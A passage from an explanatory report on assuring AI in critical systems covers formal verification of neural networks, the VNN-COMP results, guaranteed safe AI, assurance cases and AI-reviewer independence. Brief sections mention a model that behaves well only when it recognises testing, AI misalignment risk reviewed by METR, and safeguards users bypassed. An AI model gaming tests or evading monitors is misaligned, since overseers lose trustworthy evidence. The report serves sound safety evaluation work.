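But readable rules did not make Hawk safe. Although it kept aircraft far enough apart throughout, the assessor recorded one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes or a pilot responds late. A count of near collisions would have missed these faults. The experts found them by watching what Hawk did, without any explanation.

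Carvell and colleagues left communication out of the assessment, so the grades don't show whether controllers could use an agent's explanations. Researchers could test this in the project's simulator, which lets qualified controllers watch, question, interrupt and replay an agent's runs (*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, 2026). They could insert wrong recommendations into these runs and count how many the controllers catch at the speed of live traffic, with and without explanations.

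## Checking soundness

The instructors who assessed Hawk and Falcon, the air traffic agents, watched each in three half-hour exercises, which covered a tiny share of the situations an agent could meet. Some computer programs can check a rule for every case in a stated range at once, including cases nobody has tried. The value of such a check depends on whether the method is sound, meaning it never passes a bad case, and complete, meaning it never fails to pass a good one.

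Suppose that a control room could take only 1,000 switching actions, of which 900 are safe and 100 would overload a line. Four checkers might treat them like this:

| Checker | Safe actions passed, out of 900 | Dangerous actions passed, out of 100 | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 900 | 100 | No | Yes |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Cautious | 700 | 0 | Yes | No |
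| Perfect | 900 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless, so a buyer should also ask how many good cases a sound checker passes. Soundness still comes first in high-stakes work. The cautious checker leaves 200 safe actions for an engineer to examine, which takes time, but an unsound checker could approve an action that causes a blackout.

### Interval analysis by hand

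Many neural networks rely on a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A tiny network with two such steps might calculate:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1

Up to x = 0.5, the second term is zero and f equals x. Above that, f equals x − (x − 0.5), which is always 0.5. The true range of f is therefore 0 to 0.5.

Nobody can work through a network with millions of steps this way. Interval analysis instead calculates the lowest and highest value that each step could produce:

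1. x lies between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x) does too.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. The lowest possible difference is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1.

This proves that f never exceeds 1. It can't settle whether f stays below 0.6, although f does. The method is sound, but it is incomplete because step 3 subtracts the lowest value of one term from the highest value of the other, and no single x produces both.

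Spot tests have the opposite weakness, since they can refute a false claim but no number of them can prove a true one. A single test at x = 0.7 gives 0.5, which refutes the claim that f never exceeds 0.4. A lucky test could also refute either of the other two claims if it were false. A network that jumped to 2 only between x = 0.7001 and x = 0.7009 would pass 1,001 evenly spaced tests, but interval analysis would have to include the jump in its range.

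More computation can make the method more precise. If an engineer splits the range of x into ten equal pieces, then between 0.7 and 0.8 the first term is at most 0.8 and the second is at least 0.2, so f is at most 0.6. The same limit holds on every other piece, which proves the claim. But two inputs would need 100 pieces, and ten inputs would need 10 billion. Better methods therefore track how both terms depend on the same x. For all x between 0.5 and 1, they can simplify x − (x − 0.5) to 0.5. The best current tools combine this tracking with splitting.

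### Trusting the checker instead of the producer

A person can accept a proof, plan or program that passes a sound checker, no matter which person or AI produced it. This requires a precise statement of what the work must achieve and a checker that is small and well tested.

The clearest recent example comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it by working with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only code for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Reading all 17 million lines of the code at one line a second, without sleeping, would take 197 days.

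Checking a proof in Lean does not require such reading, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. MIT course notes describe the kernel as the only part that anyone has to trust, and everything else, including code written by AI, as "untrusted search".

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced full confidence in the proof, on four grounds:

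1. The formal statement of the hypothesis was correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement and not a similar one.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof, which assumes standard set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

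Mathematicians therefore accepted the result before anyone had explained its ideas. They still had to trust the statement, the checkers and set theory, but not Alpöge or Claude.

A control room could check switching actions in the same way, but it has much less time. Checking that an action stays safe after the loss of any one of 1,000 lines and generators takes 1,000 simulations. If each simulation takes a minute, 125 computers would need the engineer's full eight minutes.

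Alternatively, a second AI could review the assistant's actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much protection this adds. Suppose the assistant proposes a dangerous action in 2% of cases, and the reviewer misses 10% of the dangerous actions that testers plant. If the two AIs fail independently, the reviewer also misses 10% of the assistant's dangerous actions, so 0.2% of cases get past both. But if they learned from similar data, the reviewer might miss 40% of the assistant's dangerous actions, and 0.8% of cases would get through. The ratio between the two figures, here 4, measures how far their failures coincide. Tan cites a comparison of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors. Ghanem argues that formal proofs and other deterministic checks restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover.

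### How a valid proof can mislead

A valid proof can still mislead if its assumptions are false. The first assumption is specification fidelity, which means that the formal rule captures what people want. If the rule limits only line temperature, an action that cuts power to the whole city satisfies it, because lines that carry no current don't overheat. If engineers add a rule that 99% of customers must keep their supply, a permitted action could still cut power to a hospital in the other 1%.

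Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate a statement into Lean. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns that a computer can correctly certify the wrong theorem. Experts had years to examine the short statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has a comparably settled definition of a safe switching action.

According to Tan, approving a formal rule records a decision but doesn't prove that the rule matches the requirement. Ghanem points out that checks relying on a specification can't detect errors in it, and recommends that whoever owns the requirement review the specification and that testers plant violations of the requirement itself. A control room could have its engineers list 50 actions they would refuse to carry out, then run the list through the checker. Each action that passes points to a missing rule or an overcautious engineer. The test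 can expose gaps but can't show that none remain.

The checker's model of the world may also be wrong. If the database lists an open breaker as closed, even a sound checker will prove actions safe for the grid as recorded, which differs from the real one. Research tests can have the same limitation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of problems in which tools have to prove that a controller keeps a small drone stable. The drone's motion is modeled by a second neural network trained to approximate the physics, so the proofs apply to real drones only as far as that approximation holds.

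Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ equals 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 equals 1. A different chip may add the same numbers in a different order and get a different result, so a network that was proved to stay within a limit can still break it in operation.

This is why the competition's organisers had to change how they judge counterexamples (inputs for which the network breaks the rule). They used to accept a counterexample even if it exceeded the stated limits, as long as it did so within a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a rule while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to meet the limits exactly, and a counterexample that relies on a tolerance in the output no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that very close cases still depend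 on the software that runs the network. Engineers can leave a margin by proving, for example, that a line stays below 98% of its limit when the real requirement is 100%.

### How large a network tools can verify

The competition also gives the best picture of what current tools can do. In the main part of the 2026 competition, 13 tools faced 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a rule and a time limit. A tool had to prove that the network always followed the rule or find a counterexample. It gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems.

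| Task | Adjustable numbers in the network | Problems solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a small drone stable | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Predict how to run a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| Classify photographs with an older type of network | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Classify images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

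The aircraft problems originally each took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The type of network matters as well as its size. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain more complicated steps than the older photograph classifier. The transformer test set used networks that had already been cut down to make verification feasible. It also left out problems that a simple method could solve, so the success rate would be higher on a random sample. Even so, language models often have billions of adjustable numbers, and nothing in the competition came close to verifying one.

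The power grid problems are the most relevant to a control room. The tools had to prove that, when demand changed, a network's predictions would respect power balance and the line, generator and voltage limits, within a small tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved this in 62 cases and found counterexamples in 6. But the designers chose the size of the changes and the tolerance partly so that a simple attack would fail, and the changes don't exactly follow physical laws. The results show that tools can handle such networks, without establishing that any particular grid is safe.

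Networks that are easier to verify can be less accurate. Developers trained one network to classify small photographs, using a method that makes proofs easier. This network was trained for changes of 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value. It classified 84% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would stay correct under such changes. For a network trained for changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%. Across six such networks, 5% of the 60,000 problems remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

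A sound method can also have bugs in its implementation. The organisers recorded invalid answers from eight of the 13 tools. Agate, an early-stage tool, gave 955, largely because a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94. On a set of 60 problems that used hidden counterexamples to expose unsound tools, α,β-CROWN solved 59 but got the other one wrong. It scored lower than Vibecheck, which solved 53 and made no mistakes.

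AI wrote almost all of Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. It finished second overall in the competition without a recorded error, but the organisers often don't know the right answer, so an error may go unnoticed. In the transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, far more than the winner. Those proofs may all be correct, but the results can't confirm it, because the designers had removed most cases with counterexamples and a tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored 100%.

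Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Verifiers don't yet have to supply similar evidence when they report that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof that another program can check, as Lean's users already do. A buyer could then use a verifier written by AI without having to trust the verifier.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

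Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend such guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

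For a grid assistant, the world model might combine power-flow equations with the probabilities of storms and breaker failures. The specification might allow one blackout in 50 years, and the verifier would calculate whether the assistant stays within that limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this much confidence. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. The researchers compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but failures fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that tests, like proofs, depend on assumptions. For example, an AI that recognises when it is being tested could behave well only then.

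The main objection concerns the world model, which has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Engineers know the physics of power lines well, but a model for a chatbot that advises millions of people would have to predict human behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which supports research on such guarantees, describes these models as "challenging to construct". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest overestimating the possible effects wherever the model is uncertain. This preserves soundness, but, as with the wide range in the interval example, the verifier will fail to approve many safe actions.

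Writing the specification is also difficult. A rule that an AI must never cause harm needs formal definitions of "cause" and "harm", and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither is easy to define in general, although narrower definitions may work for a particular task. Some abilities may be impossible to write as verifiable code. The *Consensus* gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one to recognise their own mother.

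These objections are much weaker for a grid assistant with a narrow task than for a general-purpose AI. But even where a guarantee is possible, developers have to wait for it, and recent experience in the UK suggests that many won't.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas described here, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026, the new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building general verification tools.

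According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now focuses on cybersecurity and has cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. First-round projects will continue, and energy grids are still listed as a possible application. ARIA says AI advanced faster than it had expected, which disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

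Ammann thinks a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. The programme is therefore interested in certificates that are hard to find but easier to check. For example, an AI might look for a formula whose value, like energy, falls at every step until the grid settles. If a checker confirms that the value falls from every state in a given region, the grid is stable there, however the AI found the formula. The drone problems in the competition use this approach. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could prove any of them, for a network with 275 adjustable numbers, and a power grid is far more complicated.

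As AI takes over more of the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions. The programme also funds research on tools that help people examine these, for example by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions.

### Conceptual soundness in banking

Many models can't be proved correct because nobody can write a rule for them to satisfy. A bank, for example, can't prove that its forecast of how many borrowers will default is right. US bank supervisors instead ask whether a model is conceptually sound. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced their 2011 guidance.

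Under the new guidance, reviewers examine and document a model's design, including its main assumptions, the judgements behind it and the choice of data. They also look at how developers built and tested the model. They may evaluate the theory underlying some models. For others, the regulators consider it more practical to measure how interpretable the model is or compare it with other models.

Suppose a bank trains a model on nine good years in which 1% of borrowers defaulted each year. The model correctly predicts 1% for each of the next two years, but then a recession raises the rate to 11%. Before the recession, the bank could not have discovered the problem by comparing predictions with results, but a reviewer could have objected from the start that the training data contained no recession.

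The review depends on judgement, so the regulators also describe who should do it. Reviewers need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough authority to get the model changed. The regulators call this "effective challenge". Banks should also compare predictions with real outcomes and keep monitoring the model as conditions change. If a bank urgently needs a model before the review is finished, it should consider limiting its use or watching it more closely. When a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank should still try to understand the model's design and data.

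Soundness checks have no pass mark, and two competent reviewers may still disagree about an assumption. An interpretability measure helps only if it is faithful to the model, and agreement between two models is weak evidence of soundness if both learned from the same nine good years. Even a sound model is risky if someone uses it for the wrong task, such as when a control room uses a demand forecast to choose switching actions.

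The guidance is also not binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about such models. Until they issue guidance, a bank that uses an AI agent has to decide for itself what would make the agent conceptually sound.

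## Building and challenging an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. For example, if control room staff have tested their AI assistant and checked its switching actions, the assurance case explains why the results justify using it. Anyone who doubts the claim can then find the step they disagree with. Operators of British nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms have long had to write such arguments, usually called safety cases.

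### A small case for the grid assistant

A case begins with the claim it has to support. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, most of whom work for the US Department of Defense, suggest a general form: within a defined scope and throughout its life, the system will do what its owners intend without creating unacceptable risks. The control room has to fill in its own conditions and limits:

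*Version 3 of the assistant gives advice only while at most two lines are out of service and every measurement is under ten seconds old. It leads to no more than one severe failure in 100,000 recommendations that engineers act on.*

Five sub-claims could support this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous | 30,000 test overloads without a dangerous recommendation | The test overloads resemble real ones |
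| The engineer's simulator catches at least nine in ten dangerous recommendations | Testers plant 29 dangerous recommendations, and the simulator catches them all | The planted errors resemble the assistant's own |
| The database describes the grid correctly | Staff inspect 500 breakers and find no wrong entries | The other breakers are no worse |
| The assistant gives no advice outside its operating domain | It gives none in 300 tests with three lines out or old measurements | The software counts outages correctly |
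| Engineers act only on recommendations that pass the simulator | The command system refuses all others | Nobody can switch off this lock |

If all five sub-claims are true, the top claim follows by arithmetic, because a tenth of 1 in 10,000 is 1 in 100,000. But the sub-claim about the simulator is hard to support, because it has to hold for this assistant's mistakes. The assistant made no dangerous recommendations in the tests, so the testers had to invent the 29 they used.

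### Looking for reasons to doubt it

The people who wrote the case then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a step in its argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists some that could apply to almost any case, such as a hazard nobody considered or an argument affected by its author's bias.

Some doubts can be resolved. A reviewer might suspect that many of the 30,000 test overloads are near copies of one another. The testers check which disturbance each overload came from, find that no two came from the same one, and record both the doubt and the answer in the assurance case.

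Other doubts turn out to be justified. The testers used the engineer's simulator, which doesn't model voltage collapse, to decide which recommendations were dangerous. A recommendation that causes a collapse would therefore count as safe in the tests and also pass the engineer's check, which undermines two sub-claims. The control room has to add voltage modelling to the simulator and repeat the tests, or restrict the assistant to actions that can't cause a collapse.

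Staff may also be unable to settle a doubt. They found no wrong entries for 500 breakers, but by the 3/n rule, up to 6 in 1,000 could still be wrong. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim remains unsupported if an investigation neither confirms nor refutes a doubt about it. The control room therefore can't use the sub-claim about the database merely because nobody has disproved it.

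Finally, the case may have a gap. None of the five sub-claims rules out a severe failure caused by a flood of false alarms, so the top claim doesn't follow from them. The case needs either a sixth sub-claim, with its own evidence, or a narrower top claim that covers only the advice.

### When the argument is sound

Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and judging such cases, which they set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), treats a case as an approximation to a logical proof. They consider the argument sound if it meets these conditions:

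- **Every reasoning step is deductive.** If the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. The missing sub-claim about false alarms breaks this condition.
- **The evidence passes a threshold.** It has to support the claim strongly enough to be credible.
- **The search for defeaters is thorough.** The people who rely on the case have to be persuaded that no new information is likely to overturn it.

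One way to measure the strength of evidence is to compare its probability if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. A simulator that catches 99% of dangerous recommendations would catch all 29 planted ones about 75% of the time. One that catches only 80% would do so about once in 650 attempts. The test result is nearly 500 times more probable with the better simulator. By contrast, if engineers praise a good simulator 90% of the time and a poor one 80% of the time, their praise is very weak evidence that a simulator is good.

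These conditions still depend on judgement. Someone has to choose the threshold and decide when the search for doubts has gone on long enough. A proof checker does not remove this need, because the premises of an assurance case concern real breakers and people.

### How doubts add up

Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of five sub-claims, and their doubts are independent. The top claim needs all five to be true, so its probability is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With 99% confidence in each sub-claim, the probability rises to 95%, but it drops to 82% if the argument has 20 sub-claims instead of five.

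The probability of the top claim also depends on whether the sub-claims can be false together. If all five rest on one assumption and are always true or false together, the top claim has the same probability as each of them, 95%. If no two can be false at the same time, it falls to 75%. A shared assumption can therefore raise the calculated probability, but one mistake, such as a simulator without voltage limits, can then invalidate most of the case.

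Dependence has the opposite effect on backups. If either of two safeguards can prevent a blackout, shared weaknesses reduce the protection they provide together. For example, an AI reviewer adds less protection if it misses the same errors as the assistant it checks.

Doubts about the case also affect how many blackouts the control room should expect. At 2,000 recommendations a year, the top claim allows one severe failure every 50 years. Suppose the rate would be two a year if the claim were false. With 77% confidence in the claim, the expected rate is (0.77 × 0.02) + (0.23 × 2) ≈ 0.48 a year, or about one every two years. With 95% confidence, it is about one every eight years. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the case is wrong, so more tests that rely on the same assumptions would barely reduce it.

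But the percentages are guesses, and a single figure can hide a serious objection. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence can't be reduced to one measurement. They look separately at the support for a case, the attempts to refute it and the doubts that remain. The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest sub-claim than for deciding whether 77% is enough.

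### Trust the AI or guard it

In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways to support a claim about a system that contains AI. Developers can train the AI carefully, test it, build restrictions into it, and gather evidence that the AI itself is trustworthy. Or they can trust the AI very little and surround it with simpler safeguards that engineers understand and can assure by established methods. Designs can combine the two, but Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to rely mostly on safeguards.

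One of their reasons is that a model's serious faults may be numerous and individually very rare. They borrow an example from Koopman, the driverless-car specialist, about two systems that each fail once in a million uses:

| | System with few faults | System with many faults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of serious faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each one appears | Once in 100 million uses | Once in 100 billion uses |
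| Share of faults seen after a billion uses | Nearly all | About 1% |

Developers can make the system with few faults much safer by fixing each fault when it appears. Doing the same for the other system hardly improves it, because the next failure will almost certainly come from a fault they haven't seen.

A guard avoids this problem when its task is simple. For example, an AI can fly an unmanned aircraft while a conventional navigation system checks that the aircraft stays within a permitted area and takes over if it approaches the edge. The claim that the aircraft stays inside that area then depends only on the conventional system.

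Such a guard is much harder to build if it needs AI to perceive its surroundings. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same classifications to check the car's actions would have had the same problem.

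The control room's simulator has this weakness too, because it takes breaker positions from the same database as the assistant. Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding a backup with its own simple source of information. A grid already has such a backup in its protective equipment, which measures the current in each line directly.

Backups of this kind tend to act crudely, so designers don't want them to act often. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear power stations usually deal with this by using three systems. One runs the plant efficiently, and another intervenes to keep the plant within safe limits while it runs. If both fail, a highly assured third system shuts the reactor down. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest safety target, and the other two reduce how often it has to act.

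A control room could copy this arrangement, with the simulator between the assistant and the protective equipment. But a grid has no equivalent of a safe shutdown, because disconnecting a line can spread the overload. The case for the grid assistant therefore needs good evidence about the assistant and the simulator, not just the backup.

### When two models agree

If a conventional guard isn't possible, a control room could use a second AI to check the first. As Ghanem's example showed, multiplying their failure rates is justified only if they fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to demonstrate independence when the failure rates are very low.

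Two 2025 studies of language models support them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which Tan cites, compared more than 350 models. In one set of tests, with 71 models, when both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

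*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models' mistakes are, adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so only agreement beyond that level suggests shared weaknesses. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, mistakes became more similar as capability rose. When models graded other models' answers, they gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

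This makes agreement weaker evidence. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with three wrong answers. If they err independently, an answer they agree on is wrong 0.4% of the time. Now suppose that whenever one errs, the other also errs half the time, and that when both err, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as in the first set of tests. An answer they agree on is then wrong 3.4% of the time, about eight times as often.

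Both studies used older models and mainly multiple-choice questions, and neither tested switching actions. Some of the agreement may also come from wrong answer keys, which would make two models that answered correctly appear to share an error. A control room should use Ghanem's ratio to measure how far its own two AIs fail together, rather than relying on the 60% figure in its assurance case.

Multiplying failure probabilities is easier to justify when the second component is a simple guard. Suppose engineers are 99.9% confident that the guard has no faults, and the AI fails once in 10,000 uses. A guard without faults catches every failure it is meant to catch, including the difficult ones. Even if a faulty guard missed all of them, the chance that both fail on a given use would be 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10 million. This argument needs strong confidence in the guard's design,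 which nobody can have for a second language model.

### Advice for the UK nuclear regulator

The safety consultancy Adelard reached a similar position in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation. The study considers AI for tasks such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, examining inspection images, supporting operators and guiding robots that clean up old sites. It recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system, including its monitors and operators, before those of the AI component.

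The order matters because the same model can be acceptable in one system and unacceptable in another. A model that misses one in 50 cracks in inspection images may be tolerable if an inspector also examines every image, but it would be much harder to justify if the inspector saw only the images the model had flagged.

Adelard explains that an assessor can't start with the AI component because developers generally don't fully specify how it should behave, its reasoning is opaque, and tests can establish only a limited amount about it. The study mostly assumes that a model stops learning before it enters service. If it kept learning, its owners would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

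In the study, some operators are also expected to act as "intelligent supervisors" who recognise the symptoms of a failing AI. The assurance case therefore has to include a claim about the operator's performance, supported by evidence like any other claim. Bloomfield helped to found Adelard, so the agreement between the study and his work with Rushby isn't independent confirmation.

### An AI developer's case and its reviewers

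AI companies have begun to write similar arguments about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

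Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt. Dangerous capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. In the report, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment. Its review may find gaps, but it can't count as independent confirmation when the question is whether models like Claude can be trusted.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own assessment in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's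 methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The reviewers therefore accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. Limited capability is a good reason to consider a system safe, since a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its aims. But this reason weakens as models become more capable.

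Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that can cause it, tries to, and gets past the safeguards. If the chances of these three conditions are 1%, 5% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the overall risk is 1 in 4,000. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause the catastrophe, the risk rises to 1 in 80, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse. A more capable model might also be better at recognising tests, which would weaken the evidence for its alignment.

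An assurance case that relies on a model's limited capability can become outdated quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A developer making such a case should therefore state which new ability would invalidate it, and test for that ability before each release.

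Grid operators can have the same problem on a smaller scale. An assistant that can only display advice can't open a breaker by itself. Once the vendor lets it send commands, any part of the assurance case that relied on this limit no longer holds, even if the new version scores better on every test.

### When the case becomes paperwork

Critics of assurance cases often cite the 2006 loss of a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. It caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably touched a hot air pipe.

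The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had worked with the Ministry of Defence on a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. According to the inquiry, careful work would have revealed the fire risk. But the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished, it had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without reading the reports.

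The safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes a related criticism, arguing that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. AI could make this worse. Adelard mentions that the nuclear industry might use generative AI to write safety cases, which would make it easier to produce a convincing document about hazards that nobody had thought through.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases" and make them short, easy to understand and written by people who know the aircraft. Assurance 2.0 responds to objections like Leveson's by having authors search for defeaters as they build the case and record each doubt and its answer. But authors can fill in a list of doubts as mechanically as any other form. A control room could test its reviewers by planting ten errors in a copy of the case, such as a missing hazard or a test result from the wrong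 software version, and counting how many they find.

Outside review is another safeguard, although the Nimrod had an outside adviser too. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) proposes a more structured review by people who didn't build or deploy the system. The reviewers interview everyone from managers to users, compare each stage of development with a list of good practices, and recommend improvements. The researchers tried this on a tool that labels business documents and another that helps a public agency allocate housing, then interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the process is usable and uncovers problems, but neither system was comparable to a reactor or a power grid, and the trials couldn't show whether such reviews prevent failures.

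METR's work with Anthropic shows that outsiders can publicly disagree with a developer. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. METR (2026) also published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

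However, the reviewers depended on Anthropic for access. The October review of misalignment used only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it removed nothing. METR saw much more for the assessment of research speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasons for METR's published conclusions. A grid operator should settle such terms before it hires a reviewer, including who may see the evidence and who may publish the result.

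Even a well-reviewed case becomes outdated. Kapusta and colleagues make assurance conditional on ongoing maintenance, with new checks at regular intervals or after important events. A software update, a new wind farm or a change in how engineers use the assistant could each justify reopening the case.

Operating data can also show that a case is wrong before anyone is hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking minor claims that support the critical ones. For a driverless car, this could mean recording how often it comes within a metre of a pedestrian. For the control room, it could mean counting the near misses that the simulator catches. If the assistant makes only one dangerous recommendation in 10,000, the simulator should catch about one every five years. Two in the same year would then have a probability of less than 2%, so the control room should suspend the assistant until someone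 finds out why.

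## Weighing the criteria and choosing who does the task

After the tests, checks and assurance case, a control room has several kinds of results for each assistant and must decide which assistant to use, if any, and for which tasks. It can combine the results in four main ways: add up weighted scores, set a minimum for each criterion, look tasks up in a matrix, or sort tasks by the kind of evidence available for them.

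### Weighted scores

Suppose that evaluators score two new assistants from 0 to 10:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 10 | 7 |
| Explainability | 4 | 7 |
| Assurance | 3 | 8 |
| Soundness | 5 | 8 |
| Robustness | 6 | 7 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight that reflects its importance, then adds up the results. Let w be the weight of capability, and let the other four criteria share the rest equally. On those four, A averages 4.5 and B averages 7.5, so the totals are:

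A = 10w + 4.5(1 − w)

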